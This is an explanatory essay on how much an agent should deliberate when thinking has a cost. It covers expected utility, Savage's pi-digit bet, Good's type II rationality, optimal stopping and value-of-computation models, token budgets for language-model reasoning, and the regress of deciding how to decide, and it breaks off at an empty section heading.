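# How much should an AI agent think before acting when thinking itself costs resources?

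## Thinking as a costly act

Deliberation cost is the time, money, energy or computation an agent gives up by thinking before it acts. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The classical theory of rational choice describes which action an agent should take but leaves out the work of finding it. When that work uses resources, the agent must also decide how long to think. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have written about this decision since the 1950s, and AI researchers later treated it as a problem of program design.

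### Choosing by expected utility

The classical theory begins with utility, a number that stands for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. If an action a leads to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(a) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

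and a rational agent takes the action for which this sum is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the idea with a gamble that has equal chances of losing 10 euros and winning 20. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, the gamble is worth 5 euros. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, it is worth nothing.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule its modern foundation in 1944 by showing that an agent's choices fit the formula if its preferences meet three conditions. The agent must be able to rank all its options consistently, no option may be infinitely better than another, and mixing two options with the same third one must not reverse their order. These conditions don't restrict how the agent arrives at its choices, so an agent that took a year over each choice could satisfy the theory as well as one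 that took a second.

In *The Algorithmic Mind*, the philosopher Thomas Icard (2014) describes a traveler with an appointment who finds two trains at the platform and does not know which is the right one. The timetable is upstairs, and both trains will leave before the traveler can get back, so checking it means taking a later train and arriving late. Suppose arriving on time has utility 100, arriving late 60, and missing the appointment 0. If the two trains seem equally likely to be right, boarding one at random has an expected utility of 50, so the traveler should check the timetable. A traveler who is 70 percent sure of one train should board it, because boarding has an expected utility of 70 and checking has a utility of 60.

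A software agent can face a choice of the same form. Suppose a code-repair program finds a fix that it estimates is 70 percent likely to work. A working fix is worth $10 to the program's owner, and a failed one is worth nothing, so submitting the fix now has an expected value of $7. Another minute of reasoning would raise the chance of success to 90 percent and the expected value to $9, minus the cost of the minute. If the minute costs 50 cents, reasoning first is worth $8.50, and the program should keep going. If the minute costs $3, reasoning first is worth only $6, and the program should submit what it has. A real program would have to estimate the 90 percent figure, which would also take some thought.

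### What thinking costs

Some of the cost of thinking is money spent on electricity or rented processors. Delay can matter more. In another of Icard's examples, a data scientist has to tell the road authorities whether ice is likely, so that they can decide whether to spread chemicals. An exact calculation may take a few hours, and just finding out whether one is feasible takes an hour. A simulation based on random samples gives a rougher answer. The authorities can prepare sooner if they hear sooner, so a rough forecast that arrives early may be worth more than a precise one that arrives late. Thinking also displaces other activities, since a processor busy with one problem is not available for another, and a shopper who spends Saturday comparing refrigerators can't use the day for something else.

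In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, the economist John Conlisk (1996) argued that economists are inconsistent because they count every other cost but usually treat deliberation as free in their models. He used deliberation cost to explain why people rely on rules of thumb that lead to systematic errors. These rules often give adequate answers with little effort, while a more careful method would take more effort than the better answer is worth. For example, consumers tend to choose large appliances that are cheap to buy and expensive to run, even when the lower price does not make up for the higher energy bills. Most people rarely buy large appliances, so learning to choose well may take more effort than the savings are worth. The example is suggestive at best, because shortsightedness would lead to the same purchases, and Conlisk himself classed it with evidence that allows more than one explanation.

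A computer simulation can isolate the effect because the experimenter sets the penalty for thinking. Icard simulated agents that chose among actions with payoffs between 0 and 100. Before choosing, an agent could draw random samples from its model of the world, much as a person might imagine several ways things could turn out. Each sample carried an average penalty of 1.5 points. Over 100,000 runs, agents that always drew one sample averaged 65.6 points after penalties, and those that drew two or three averaged 67.4. The average then fell steadily, to 61.1 for agents that drew nine. The best number of samples depends on the penalty Icard chose, but one would expect this rise and fall wherever each further step of thinking adds less than the one before and carries the same penalty.

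### How thinking differs from gathering evidence

The traveler at the station lacks a fact about the world, and the fact is on a sheet of paper upstairs. Icard also considers a driver who must choose between two highways. The driver can recall how crowded each road usually is at that hour, remember whether there was construction on one of them, and consider which is more pleasant to drive. The driver learns nothing new from outside, but thinking still improves the choice by using what the driver already knew.

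*How to Decide How to Decide How to*, by the economist Barton Lipman (1991), describes a choice between $100 for certain and a payment that depends on a given 500-digit number. The payment is zero if the number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can see the number and knows what a prime is, so it has all the information it needs, yet it may have no idea which option pays more. Lipman's point is that knowing a fact does not mean knowing everything it implies, just as nobody who knows the axioms of set theory knows all the theorems that follow from them.

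The best-known case of this kind comes from Leonard Savage, a statistician who did much to build the theory of expected utility. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. If a correct bet wins $10 and computing the digit would cost $50, it is sensible to pick a digit at random and accept a one-in-ten chance of winning.

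The theory rules out this answer. The definition of π fixes each of its digits, so a statement such as "this digit is 7" is either a logical truth or a contradiction. The laws of probability assign 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, so a bettor who obeys them must be certain of the correct digit, and one who gives each digit a one-in-ten chance violates them. To obey them fully, the bettor would have to compute the digit, at a loss of $40. Savage asked whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

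The trouble comes from assuming logical omniscience, a term Lipman credits to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. An agent is logically omniscient if it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. No person or machine is logically omniscient, and one that was would gain nothing from thinking because it would already know every conclusion. A theory that makes this assumption can therefore put a value on evidence but not on thinking.

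Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how to repair the theory. Some keep omniscience as the ideal and try to measure how far the bettor's uncertainty falls short of it. The statistician I. J. Good suggested asking not about the digit but about an accomplice who knows it and gives only partial hints. The bettor can be uncertain about the accomplice without breaking any law of probability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this changes what the uncertainty is about.

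Hintikka's own proposal, which Lipman adopts, is to let an agent treat some logically impossible states as possible. The bettor starts with ten candidate digits, nine of which are logically impossible, though the bettor has not yet detected this. Computation rules out those nine. A step of thinking then works like an experiment, because the agent does not know the result in advance and the result changes its probabilities. The agent can weigh that step against the resources it uses, just as the traveler weighs the trip upstairs. The drawback is that the agent's probabilities are no longer fully consistent with logic. This seems acceptable for agents with limited time, because the alternative is a theory that cannot represent their problem at all.

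Icard distinguishes two problems in Savage's example. The first is how to describe a mind that knows the premises but not the conclusion. The second, which Icard considers more pressing, is how such a mind should decide whether to work the conclusion out. We can make progress on the second problem without settling the first, since a driver can judge that ten seconds' thought about traffic is worthwhile without any theory of impossible states.

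### Good enough, or best after costs

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon doubted that people ever carry out the calculations in the classical theory for choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure in which the agent sets an aspiration level, a standard that separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, and searches until it finds an option that meets it. Simon's example is a homeowner selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The owner takes the first offer of at least $15,000 and does not try to work out the best price the market could yield.

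Simon later called this satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he said satisficing models give good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation. He estimated, for example, that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, and then checking the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of two test positions. A satisficing agent also doesn't need to estimate the resources further search would use, because it stops when it meets its standard. But it needs some way to set that standard. Simon himself asked how the homeowner could rationally arrive at an acceptable price, and an owner who sets it badly will sell too cheaply or wait too long.

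Good kept the idea of maximizing but changed what the agent maximizes. Under type I rationality, the classical rule, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, ignoring the effort of finding it. *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (Good, 1971) defines type II rationality as the recommendation to maximize expected utility while "allowing for the cost of theorizing". In Savage's example, a type I agent bets on the correct digit, however much work it takes to find, while a type II agent compares ways of reaching a decision, including the effort each takes, and guesses.

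Good added that type II rationality involves accepting that judgments can be revised. He called probabilities that change through thinking, without new evidence, "dynamic probabilities". The bettor's one-in-ten is a dynamic probability, and it is reasonable until someone does the computation.

Type II rationality comes closer than type I to what a real agent could aim at. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) argued that the classical ideal had held AI back by setting requirements that no machine can meet, which opened a wide gap between theory and practice. But type II rationality still seems unrealistic, according to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, because it requires an agent to manage its own deliberation perfectly. To always spend exactly the right amount of thought, an agent would need to know a great deal in advance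 about what further thinking would produce.

### Language models and the price of a thought

For most of this history the cost of thinking was hard to observe, but with language models it can be measured and users can be billed for it. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Many current models write out working before they answer or act, and the tokens in that working are called reasoning tokens. They are one form of test-time compute, the computation a model uses when answering or acting rather than during training. Producing several answers and choosing among them also uses test-time compute. More of it often improves results on hard problems, but every token takes time and uses hardware that could be serving another request. Someone therefore has to decide how much computation a model uses on each task, either by setting a limit in advance or by training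 the model to judge for itself. A system that handles millions of requests a day faces Savage's problem millions of times a day, and handling it poorly affects the system's running costs, speed and quality of work.

Icard's simulation included one more agent, which used a simple rule to choose how many samples to draw based only on the charge per sample. It drew fifteen when the charge was very low, one when it was high, and intermediate numbers otherwise. Icard charged the agent as much for consulting the rule as for drawing one sample. It still averaged 68.5 points, more than any agent that drew a fixed number, so some thought about how much to think was worthwhile even after the charge for it. But Icard had written the rule beforehand, and the agent never had to judge whether it was a good one. An agent that did would have to think about that question too, and then perhaps about how much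 thought the question deserved, which starts a regress.

The remaining questions are when an agent should stop thinking and act, and who or what decides when to stop, if deciding also takes thought.

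## When one more step of thinking is worth its cost

An agent should keep thinking as long as it can expect the next step of thought to improve its decision by more than that step costs, and then act. Economists call the expected improvement from one more unit of thinking the marginal gain, and the resources that unit uses the marginal cost. In 1964 the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt used the phrase "optimally imperfect decision" for a choice made by stopping when the two are equal. More calculation would still improve such a decision, but by less than the calculation would cost.

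Icard's simulated agents illustrate the rule. Agents that drew three samples scored the same after penalties as those that drew two, so the third sample must have raised the average payoff by the amount of its penalty.

### Choosing how much effort to spend

Conlisk wrote the rule as a maximization problem. Suppose a firm has to set a price X, and its profit Π(X) is highest at some price X*. The firm has all the information it needs to find X*, but the calculation is very long. It also has a rule of thumb that takes no effort, such as charging last year's price. Effort T moves the firm's choice from the rule of thumb toward X*, with some randomness along the way, because a firm that could predict where its thinking would lead would already have the answer. If each unit of effort costs C, the firm should choose the T that maximizes

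E[Π(X(T))] − CT,

where X(T) is the price it arrives at after effort T. If C is very high, the firm does no thinking and charges last year's price. If thinking is free, it continues until it reaches X*. In between, its price reflects a mixture of habit, reasoning and luck.

Baumol and Quandt wrote that one could "easily formulate" the conditions for an optimally imperfect decision. Conlisk questioned the word "easily", since Baumol and Quandt did not present a model and few economists did over the next three decades. Such a model is hard to build partly because it must specify how effort improves decisions, and economists know much less about this than about how labor and machinery produce goods.

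### A model of when to halt

Computer scientists could be more specific because they could measure how a program's answer improved as it ran. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) studied how to divide time between planning a solution and carrying it out. They began with the simpler problem of when to stop, and worked out the best stopping time for a program whose answer gets steadily better. In one of their examples, a computed result for a medical decision becomes more accurate while the patient waits for treatment.

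The quality of the answer starts at 0 and approaches 1, the value of a complete solution. After t seconds it is 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures how fast the program closes the remaining gap. If k is 0.1, the program closes a little under 10 percent of the gap each second. Delay costs c per second, so the net value of thinking for t seconds is

u(t) = 1 − e^(−kt) − ct.

At time t the answer is improving at a rate of ke^(−kt) per second. The program should stop when this rate has fallen to c. Setting ke^(−kt) equal to c and solving for t gives

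t* = −ln(c/k)/k.

With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds, which gives a net value of about 0.23. Doubling the cost of delay, c, to 0.08 reduces the best run time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to about 0.02. The table shows both cases and two other values of c.

| Cost per second (c) | Best stopping time | Quality of answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.1 s | 0.80 | 0.48 |
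| 0.04 | 9.16 s | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 2.23 s | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0 s | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the cost per second equals k, the rate at which the answer improves at the start. The rate only falls from there, so no amount of thinking is worth its cost.

A slow reasoner should sometimes stop sooner than a fast one. With c at 0.04, the formula gives a run time of 8.05 seconds for a program twice as fast as the original (k = 0.2), but only 4.46 seconds for one half as fast (k = 0.05). The fast program stops early because it has already closed most of the gap, while the slow one does so because its progress soon becomes too small to justify the delay.

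How much an agent should shorten its thinking when the cost of delay rises depends on how its answers improve with time. Doubling the cost from 0.04 to 0.08 cut the best thinking time by about three quarters. Horvitz and Breese also considered a curve that flattens out more gradually, where quality after time t is 1 − 1/(kt^a). The best stopping time at cost c is then (a/(kc))^(1/(a+1)), so if a is 1, doubling the cost cuts the best time by only 29 percent.

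The same calculation applies to language models, with tokens in place of seconds. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, take a model's chance of answering correctly and subtract a penalty for the tokens it generates. The model should stop when another token would add less to that chance than its penalty. The gains run out quickly on easy questions but can continue for thousands of tokens on hard ones. In one example from *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), doubling the weight on computation from 0.5 to 1 lowered the best stopping point from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. This two-thirds reduction is closer to the steep response in Horvitz and Breese's first model than to the gentle one in their second.

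### When delay shrinks the reward

So far each second or token has had a fixed price. For an agent acting in a changing environment, delay may instead reduce the value of whatever it eventually does. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) treats delay this way. The agent can stop at a series of checkpoints, and each one it passes multiplies its eventual reward by a number γ between 0 and 1. If stopping at checkpoint t₁ succeeds with probability ρ₁ and stopping at the later checkpoint t₂ succeeds with probability ρ₂, waiting is worthwhile when

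(ln ρ₂ − ln ρ₁)/(t₂ − t₁) ≥ −ln γ.

The logarithms make the decision depend on proportional improvement. If γ is 0.95, waiting for another checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 5.3 percent of its current level. An agent with a 50 percent chance should wait one checkpoint to reach 53 percent, but an agent with a 90 percent chance shouldn't wait to reach 93 percent, because it loses more by delaying its better answer.

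That system counts an action as a success if it matches the one the model would have chosen after reasoning in full. This makes success easy to measure without a human grader, but it also rewards stopping early with a wrong answer if full reasoning would have led to the same mistake.

### When the marginal rule stops too soon

Suppose a program is looking for a bug in some code, and each minute of searching costs 1. In the first minute it eliminates the obvious causes, which is worth 3. It spends the second and third minutes reading unfamiliar code, which is worth 0.5 per minute. In the fourth minute it finds the bug, which is worth 6. A program that follows the marginal rule stops after the first minute with a net gain of 2, because the second minute is worth less than it costs. If it had continued through the fourth minute, its net gain would have been 6.

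The marginal rule finds a peak in the net value of thinking, but a later peak may be higher. Horvitz and Breese gave two conditions that together ensure a single peak: the marginal gain always shrinks, and the marginal cost never falls. If either condition fails, the agent may have to compare several stopping times, including not thinking at all. Wu and colleagues likewise assume that the gains from extra tokens eventually diminish, and they describe the stopping point they derive as a local optimum.

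Diminishing gains are a reasonable assumption for a program that refines a numerical estimate, but a less plausible one for a search that produces nothing useful until it succeeds. Someone trying to prove a theorem may have no more results after two hours than after one, and a rule based only on the last hour's progress would end most such attempts.

### Putting a value on an uncertain result

The code-repair program could predict the result of each minute of thinking, but an agent usually can't tell whether a particular piece of thinking will help. In 1968, James Matheson and I. J. Good each suggested that an agent could treat a computation as a gamble and calculate its expected value. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to think about next and when to stop. They applied it to board games in *On Optimal Game-Tree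 Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989).

At any moment the agent has an estimate U(a) of the utility of each available action a. If it had to act now, it would take the action with the highest estimate. A computation S replaces the estimates with new ones, U_S(a), after which a different action may look best. If the agent acts as soon as S is finished, the value of the computation is

VOC(S) = E[max U_S(a)] − max U(a) − cost(S).

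The first term is the agent's expected utility if it computes first and then takes the action that looks best. The second is its expected utility if it acts now. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats until no computation has a positive value.

Suppose an agent must choose between A, worth 10, and B, worth 20 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise. The expected value of B is 7.4, so an agent that acts now chooses A and gets 10. If the agent could first run a computation that reveals what B is worth, then with probability 0.3 it would learn that B is worth 20 and switch to it, and with probability 0.7 it would stay with A. Its expected payoff would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10, or 13. The computation therefore raises the expected payoff by 3, and the agent should run it if it costs less than that.

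All of this value comes from the chance that the agent will change its mind. If A were worth 25 instead of 10, the agent would choose A whatever it found out about B. It would be just as uncertain about B as before, but resolving that uncertainty would be worth nothing. The same would be true if A were worth 1, because the agent would choose B either way.

In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), Russell used a formula that makes this explicit. Let α be the value of the current best move, and let p(x) be the probability density of the value x that a rival move might have after further computation. The expected benefit of that computation is

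∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x greater than α.

Outcomes in which the rival stays below α contribute nothing. In the example with A and B, the only outcome above 10 is 20, which exceeds A by 10 and has probability 0.3, again giving 3. By the same reasoning, a program can ignore a position and everything that follows from it if examining that position could not change which move looks best.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman applied similar reasoning to intensive care in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989). In their example, a 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she is not, a ventilator exposes her to pneumonia and a long hospital stay for no benefit. Treatment is better if the probability of respiratory failure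 exceeds a threshold that depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

The program computes upper and lower limits on that probability and gradually narrows them. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the limits have reached 0.40 and 0.65. The exact probability is still unknown, but every value between the limits favors the ventilator, so more computation would only delay treatment. Horvitz and colleagues tested their method on a network of 37 medical variables and found that the estimate could cross the decision threshold well before the program finished calculating.

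### Looking only one step ahead

The formula for VOC(S) values each computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts. A stopping rule that relies on this assumption is called myopic. It can go wrong when several computations are useful together but not separately.

Suppose again that A is worth 10, but B is now worth 20 if two independent checks both pass and 0 otherwise. Each check passes with probability 0.5, so B has an expected value of 5 and the agent prefers A. If the agent runs one check and it fails, B is worth 0. If the check passes, B's expected value rises to 10, which only ties with A. The agent can't do better than 10 in either case, so a single check is worth nothing, and an agent following the myopic rule refuses to run it however few resources it uses.

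An agent that looks two steps ahead can first consider what happens if the first check passes. A second check would then show with equal probability that B is worth 20 or 0, so the agent could expect 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, which is 5 more than without the second check. The agent can plan to run the second check only if the first passes, which happens half the time. Before costs, this plan gains 2.5 on average, and it uses an average of 1.5 checks, so it is worthwhile if each check costs less than about 1.67. At a cost of 1 per check, the agent can expect a net payoff of 11, compared with 10 under the myopic rule.

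This method of working backward applies to any number of steps. At each point, the value of the agent's position is the larger of two quantities:

V(now) = max{value of acting now, E[V(after the next step)] − cost of the next step}.

This is a Bellman equation. Because V appears on both sides, the value of the next step includes the value of whatever the agent might sensibly do afterward. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to a language model that can either answer or keep reasoning at the end of each paragraph.

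The example with two checks is artificial, but the problem is common. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2009), Krause and Guestrin showed that information need not have diminishing returns even in very simple probability models, because it can take several observations to justify a change of action. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), Callaway, Gul and colleagues give the example of an official deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits would do great harm, so one reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off an evacuation, but two or more might be.

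Callaway and colleagues also measured how much the myopic rule can lose. Their simulated agent had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, earning 1 point for a correct prediction and losing 1 for a wrong one. It could first take up to 29 noisy hints, each of which reduced its score. An agent that starts out undecided and follows the myopic rule never takes more than one hint, because a second would either agree with the first or cancel it out, and neither result would give the agent a reason to switch its prediction. Where taking more than one hint was worthwhile, a learned rule that also accounted for later hints did 20.3 percent better on average than the myopic rule.

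Some computations are useful only because they show the agent what to think about next. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a diagnostic problem in which one test identifies the patient's context but reveals nothing about the disease. The context determines which of the other tests are informative. A rule that looks only one step ahead gives the context test a value of zero, while a rule that looks two steps ahead gives it a positive value. Similarly, choosing a method for a mathematics problem doesn't supply any part of the answer but can save a lot of wasted work.

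### Why programmers use the myopic rule anyway

The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. An expert system (a program that gives advice in a specialized field) with ten medical tests available could run them in more than 3.6 million different orders, and it could also change its plan after each result. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991), David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Blackford Middleton noted that builders of expert systems had turned to myopic analysis, which looks only one test ahead, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests.

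The myopic rule can also perform well despite its flaws. Russell and Wefald called its central assumption "untenable in general", but their myopic program for the board game Othello soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play it can prove irrelevant. Russell's later version won six of eight games against an alpha-beta program that looked six moves ahead. Eight games are too few to show which program was the better player, but Russell's examined far fewer positions, about 76,000 compared with about 4.6 million.

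Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever the myopic rule calls for more thinking, the best possible policy would also continue. The rule can therefore be wrong only when it calls for stopping. Stopping is correct if the rule would also call for it at every position the agent could reach by thinking further. This condition fails in the two-check example if a check costs less than 5, because the rule would call for a second check once the agent had passed the first.

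Hay and colleagues also tested a compromise called the blinkered policy. An agent using it can plan any number of computations ahead, but only about one action at a time. This is enough to solve the two-check example, since both checks concern B. In simulated choices among 25 options, the blinkered policy did much better than the myopic rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change the choice.

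Another shortcut is to stop once the agent is confident enough in its current answer. Suppose a language model is working on two problems and has a 60 percent chance of being right on each. Another page of reasoning would raise the chance to 95 percent on the first problem but wouldn't help on the second. With a threshold of 50 percent, the model stops too early on the first problem, and with a threshold of 90 percent, it wastes tokens on the second. Ehab and colleagues proved that the best fixed threshold can capture an arbitrarily small share of the available value, even when the model knows its exact chance of being right. Confidence in the current answer is therefore not enough to decide whether to continue, though the proof doesn't show that such cases are typical.

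### Spending more than the decision is worth

Hay and colleagues proved that an agent following the best policy spends, on average, no more on a decision than the decision is worth. Its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain if it could learn everything relevant for free. In the two-check example this value is 2.5, so if each check costs 1, the agent should expect to run at most 2.5 checks, and the best plan runs 1.5 on average.

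In a particular case, however, an agent following the best policy can still spend far more. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, at a small cost each time. If successes and failures keep canceling out, the agent keeps returning to its starting position. If it was right to simulate then, it is right to simulate again, because the agent cannot recover what it has already spent. This can continue indefinitely, though a very long run is extremely unlikely.

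An agent can avoid such runs if every computation makes the next one less informative. Suppose the uncertain option's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each simulation then moves the agent's estimate less than the one before. Hay and colleagues showed that the best policy in this case runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each. If a simulation costs one hundredth of the value of a success, the agent should run at most 22.

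### What the agent must already know

To use any of these rules, an agent needs information about its own thinking. To apply the marginal rule, it must know how fast its answers improve and how much it loses by delaying. To calculate the value of a computation, it needs an estimate of every action's utility and a probability for each way the computation might change those estimates. If it also plans for later computations, it needs the same information about every one it might perform.

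In practice, researchers usually collected this information beforehand. Russell's Othello program used statistics on how a position's estimated value tends to change when a program examines it more deeply. Horvitz and colleagues timed their medical program and found that, in a typical case, the gap between its upper and lower limits halved every 36 seconds. They suggested that a program could gather more such measurements while idle. In a summary of the theory, *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), Liu noted that the agent has to approximate because it does not know the utilities in advance.

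A program that overestimates k can do worse by thinking than by acting immediately. Suppose it follows Horvitz and Breese's formula with c at 0.04 and uses an estimate of 0.1 for k, so it runs for 9.16 seconds. If k is really 0.03, its answer reaches a quality of only 0.24 in that time, while the penalty for the delay is 0.37. The program could test its own speed first, but the test would also take time, and the program would need some idea of how much a better estimate of k was worth.

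Applying the rule takes work too. Horvitz and Breese allowed a fixed amount of time for calculating when to stop, which they set at 0.01 seconds in their example. This is realistic when someone has already solved the equation and the program only has to insert the numbers. For the choice between a known option and one with an unknown success rate, Hay and colleagues found a way to calculate the best policy whose running time grows with 1/c², where c is the cost of each simulation. Halving c can therefore quadruple the work of deciding when to stop simulating.

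Conlisk asked why an agent that cannot find the best action could find the best amount of effort to put into looking for it, since the second problem is often harder. If the agent limits its effort on the second problem too, it must decide how much effort to put into that, which leads to the regress.

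## The regress of deciding how to decide

Conlisk expressed the regress with two symbols. P is the original problem of finding the best action, with thinking treated as free. F is an operation that takes a problem and adds the cost of solving it. Applying F again and again gives the series

P, F(P), F²(P), F³(P), …

For the firm that has to set a price, P is the problem of finding the most profitable price, and F(P) is the problem of choosing the effort T that maximizes E[Π(X(T))] − CT. Finding the best T is also work, and this formula leaves it out. F²(P) includes it. Conlisk did not write F²(P) out, but if the firm puts effort S into choosing T, it has to find the S that maximizes

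E[Π(X(T(S))) − C·T(S)] − CS,

where T(S) is the amount of effort it settles on after thinking about the matter for S. Finding the best S takes effort as well, and the new formula does not count that effort.

Each problem after P therefore includes the cost of solving the one before it but not the cost of solving itself. As the economist Philippe Mongin wrote in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost." The same omission affected the code-repair program's expected gain of $1.50 from another minute of reasoning. That figure depended on an estimate of how much the minute would help. If making the estimate used 10 cents' worth of computation, the $1.50 did not include that cost. The program could calculate whether such estimates are worth 10 cents, but doing so would use more computation.

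F is also harder to specify the second time. To write F²(P), an economist must know how effort improves the firm's price and how effort improves the firm's choice of effort. The second relationship is even harder to observe.

### Early statements

The earliest economic or statistical remark that Conlisk quotes is Savage's, from 1954. Savage was discussing a person who guesses which of two eggs is good and who might think harder for a dollar than for a penny. He pretended that thinking is free. He admitted that treating calculation as an act the person must choose would be more realistic, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

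Conlisk also cites a 1968 page by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. In 1975 the economist Sidney Winter wrote that an optimization that covers everything, including its own costs, "sounds like it may involve the logical difficulties of self-reference". Mongin credits Winter, not Simon, with first raising the problem in the debate about bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited time and computing ability. Simon never discussed it, and Mongin suggests that this was because Simon mainly wanted to describe how people decide, not to judge whether they decide rationally. In 1977 Leif Johansen, who wrote about economic planning, concluded that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

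Most of these remarks are a sentence or two long. By 1996 Conlisk had found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail: a 1988 paper by Mongin and Bernard Walliser, Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), and a 1991 paper by Lipman. Mongin's list adds a 1982 chapter by Hans Göttinger and an article Mongin published in French in 1984. The list is still short, even though the regress affects every model in which people weigh the resources that thinking uses.

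### Three different problems

The series P, F(P), F²(P) does not by itself show what goes wrong, and writers have drawn different conclusions from it. The philosophy paper *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* refers to a family of regress problems, three of which are easy to confuse.

An agent might have to make infinitely many choices before it could act, if every choice required an earlier choice about how to make it. Before choosing a price, a firm would have to choose how much effort to put into that choice, and before that, how to choose the amount of effort, and so on, so it would never set a price. Real firms do set prices, so they must do some things without first choosing how to do them. For example, a firm may charge last year's price out of habit. Similarly, a chess program instructed to think for 30 seconds per move will move after 30 seconds without considering whether another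 limit would be better.

The regress also creates a problem for the theorist, who may be unable to describe the agent's situation completely. Lipman's example is a choice between $100 and a payment that depends on whether a 500-digit number is prime. A description with only these two options is incomplete, because the agent could also try to work out the answer on a calculator. The agent may then be unsure whether the calculator can handle such a long number. It could buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language, so the theorist must add those options too, along with any uncertainty about which book to buy. A complete description in Lipman's sense would include the agent's uncertainty about every option and, as further options, all the ways of reducing that uncertainty.

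*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* builds a similar series of decision problems for someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In D₀, the options are amounts of money. D₁ adds methods of deliberating about the amount, and D₂ adds methods of choosing a method. Each problem improves on the last in the same way, so there is no obvious place to stop.

The regress matters to economists because, as Lipman argued, they have two ways to model a person with limited rationality. They can assume that the person follows some rule, but then the choice of rule may seem arbitrary. Or they can derive the person's behavior from an optimal choice, but then they either ignore the limits on rationality or start the regress. In Lipman's account, the theorist works through the regress to find a suitable model, and the agent never has to.

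The third problem is whether an agent can justify any use of resources without relying on a rule that nobody has justified. Suppose a manager asks why the firm spent two days on a price, and the staff reply that company policy allows two days for decisions of that size. The manager asks why the company has that policy, learns that a consultant recommended it, and can then ask why the firm trusted the consultant. The answers must run out, repeat themselves or go on forever. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin observes that people in daily life do stop at some point, and takes the problem to be explaining what would make stopping rational. Similar reasoning appears in arguments about whether AI agents can use computation sensibly.

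### Why solving one problem leaves the others

The chess program with the 30-second limit moves on time, but that doesn't justify the limit, which may be a poor one. Nor does it give a theorist a complete description of the program's situation, which would have to include every other limit, every rule for varying the limit from move to move, and every way of choosing among those rules.

Some economists dismiss the regress, arguing that people think through only a few levels. Mongin replied that this moves the difficulty from the agent to the economist. Suppose people optimize only up to the third level. A calculation at the fourth might overturn the result of the third, so the economist can't be sure that these people are optimizing. The economist could answer that they optimize unconsciously at the higher levels, but would then have to say what thinking costs at those levels, which brings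 back the regress. Mongin's argument works against economists who want optimization to explain everything, but not against those who accept that habit or learning takes over at some level. Conlisk thought something like this was probably necessary, and advised economists to go no further than F(P) in practice.

A complete description would not solve the other two problems either. It might contain infinitely many options, and *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that real agents do not work with anything so elaborate. But the paper also distinguishes the problem an agent faces from the way the agent pictures it, which weakens the objection. Someone catching a ball, for example, faces a problem in mechanics without writing down any equations. Still, a complete description of that problem would not tell the catcher how to move.

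It also would not show that the agent spends its resources well. Lipman assumes that agents choose whatever they perceive as best, and he allows that their perceptions may be "totally inaccurate". An agent wrongly convinced that a week of calculation will be worthwhile will spend the week calculating. Lipman's model can describe this agent as completely as one that stops after an hour for good reason.

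Even a sound justification for stopping has no effect on an agent that cannot act on it. A driver choosing between two highways might have good reason to stop thinking after ten seconds, even without anyone having listed all the ways the driver could have continued. But an agent whose program makes it check each decision once more, including the decision to stop checking, would keep going even if it had the same good reason to stop.

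### Ryle's argument

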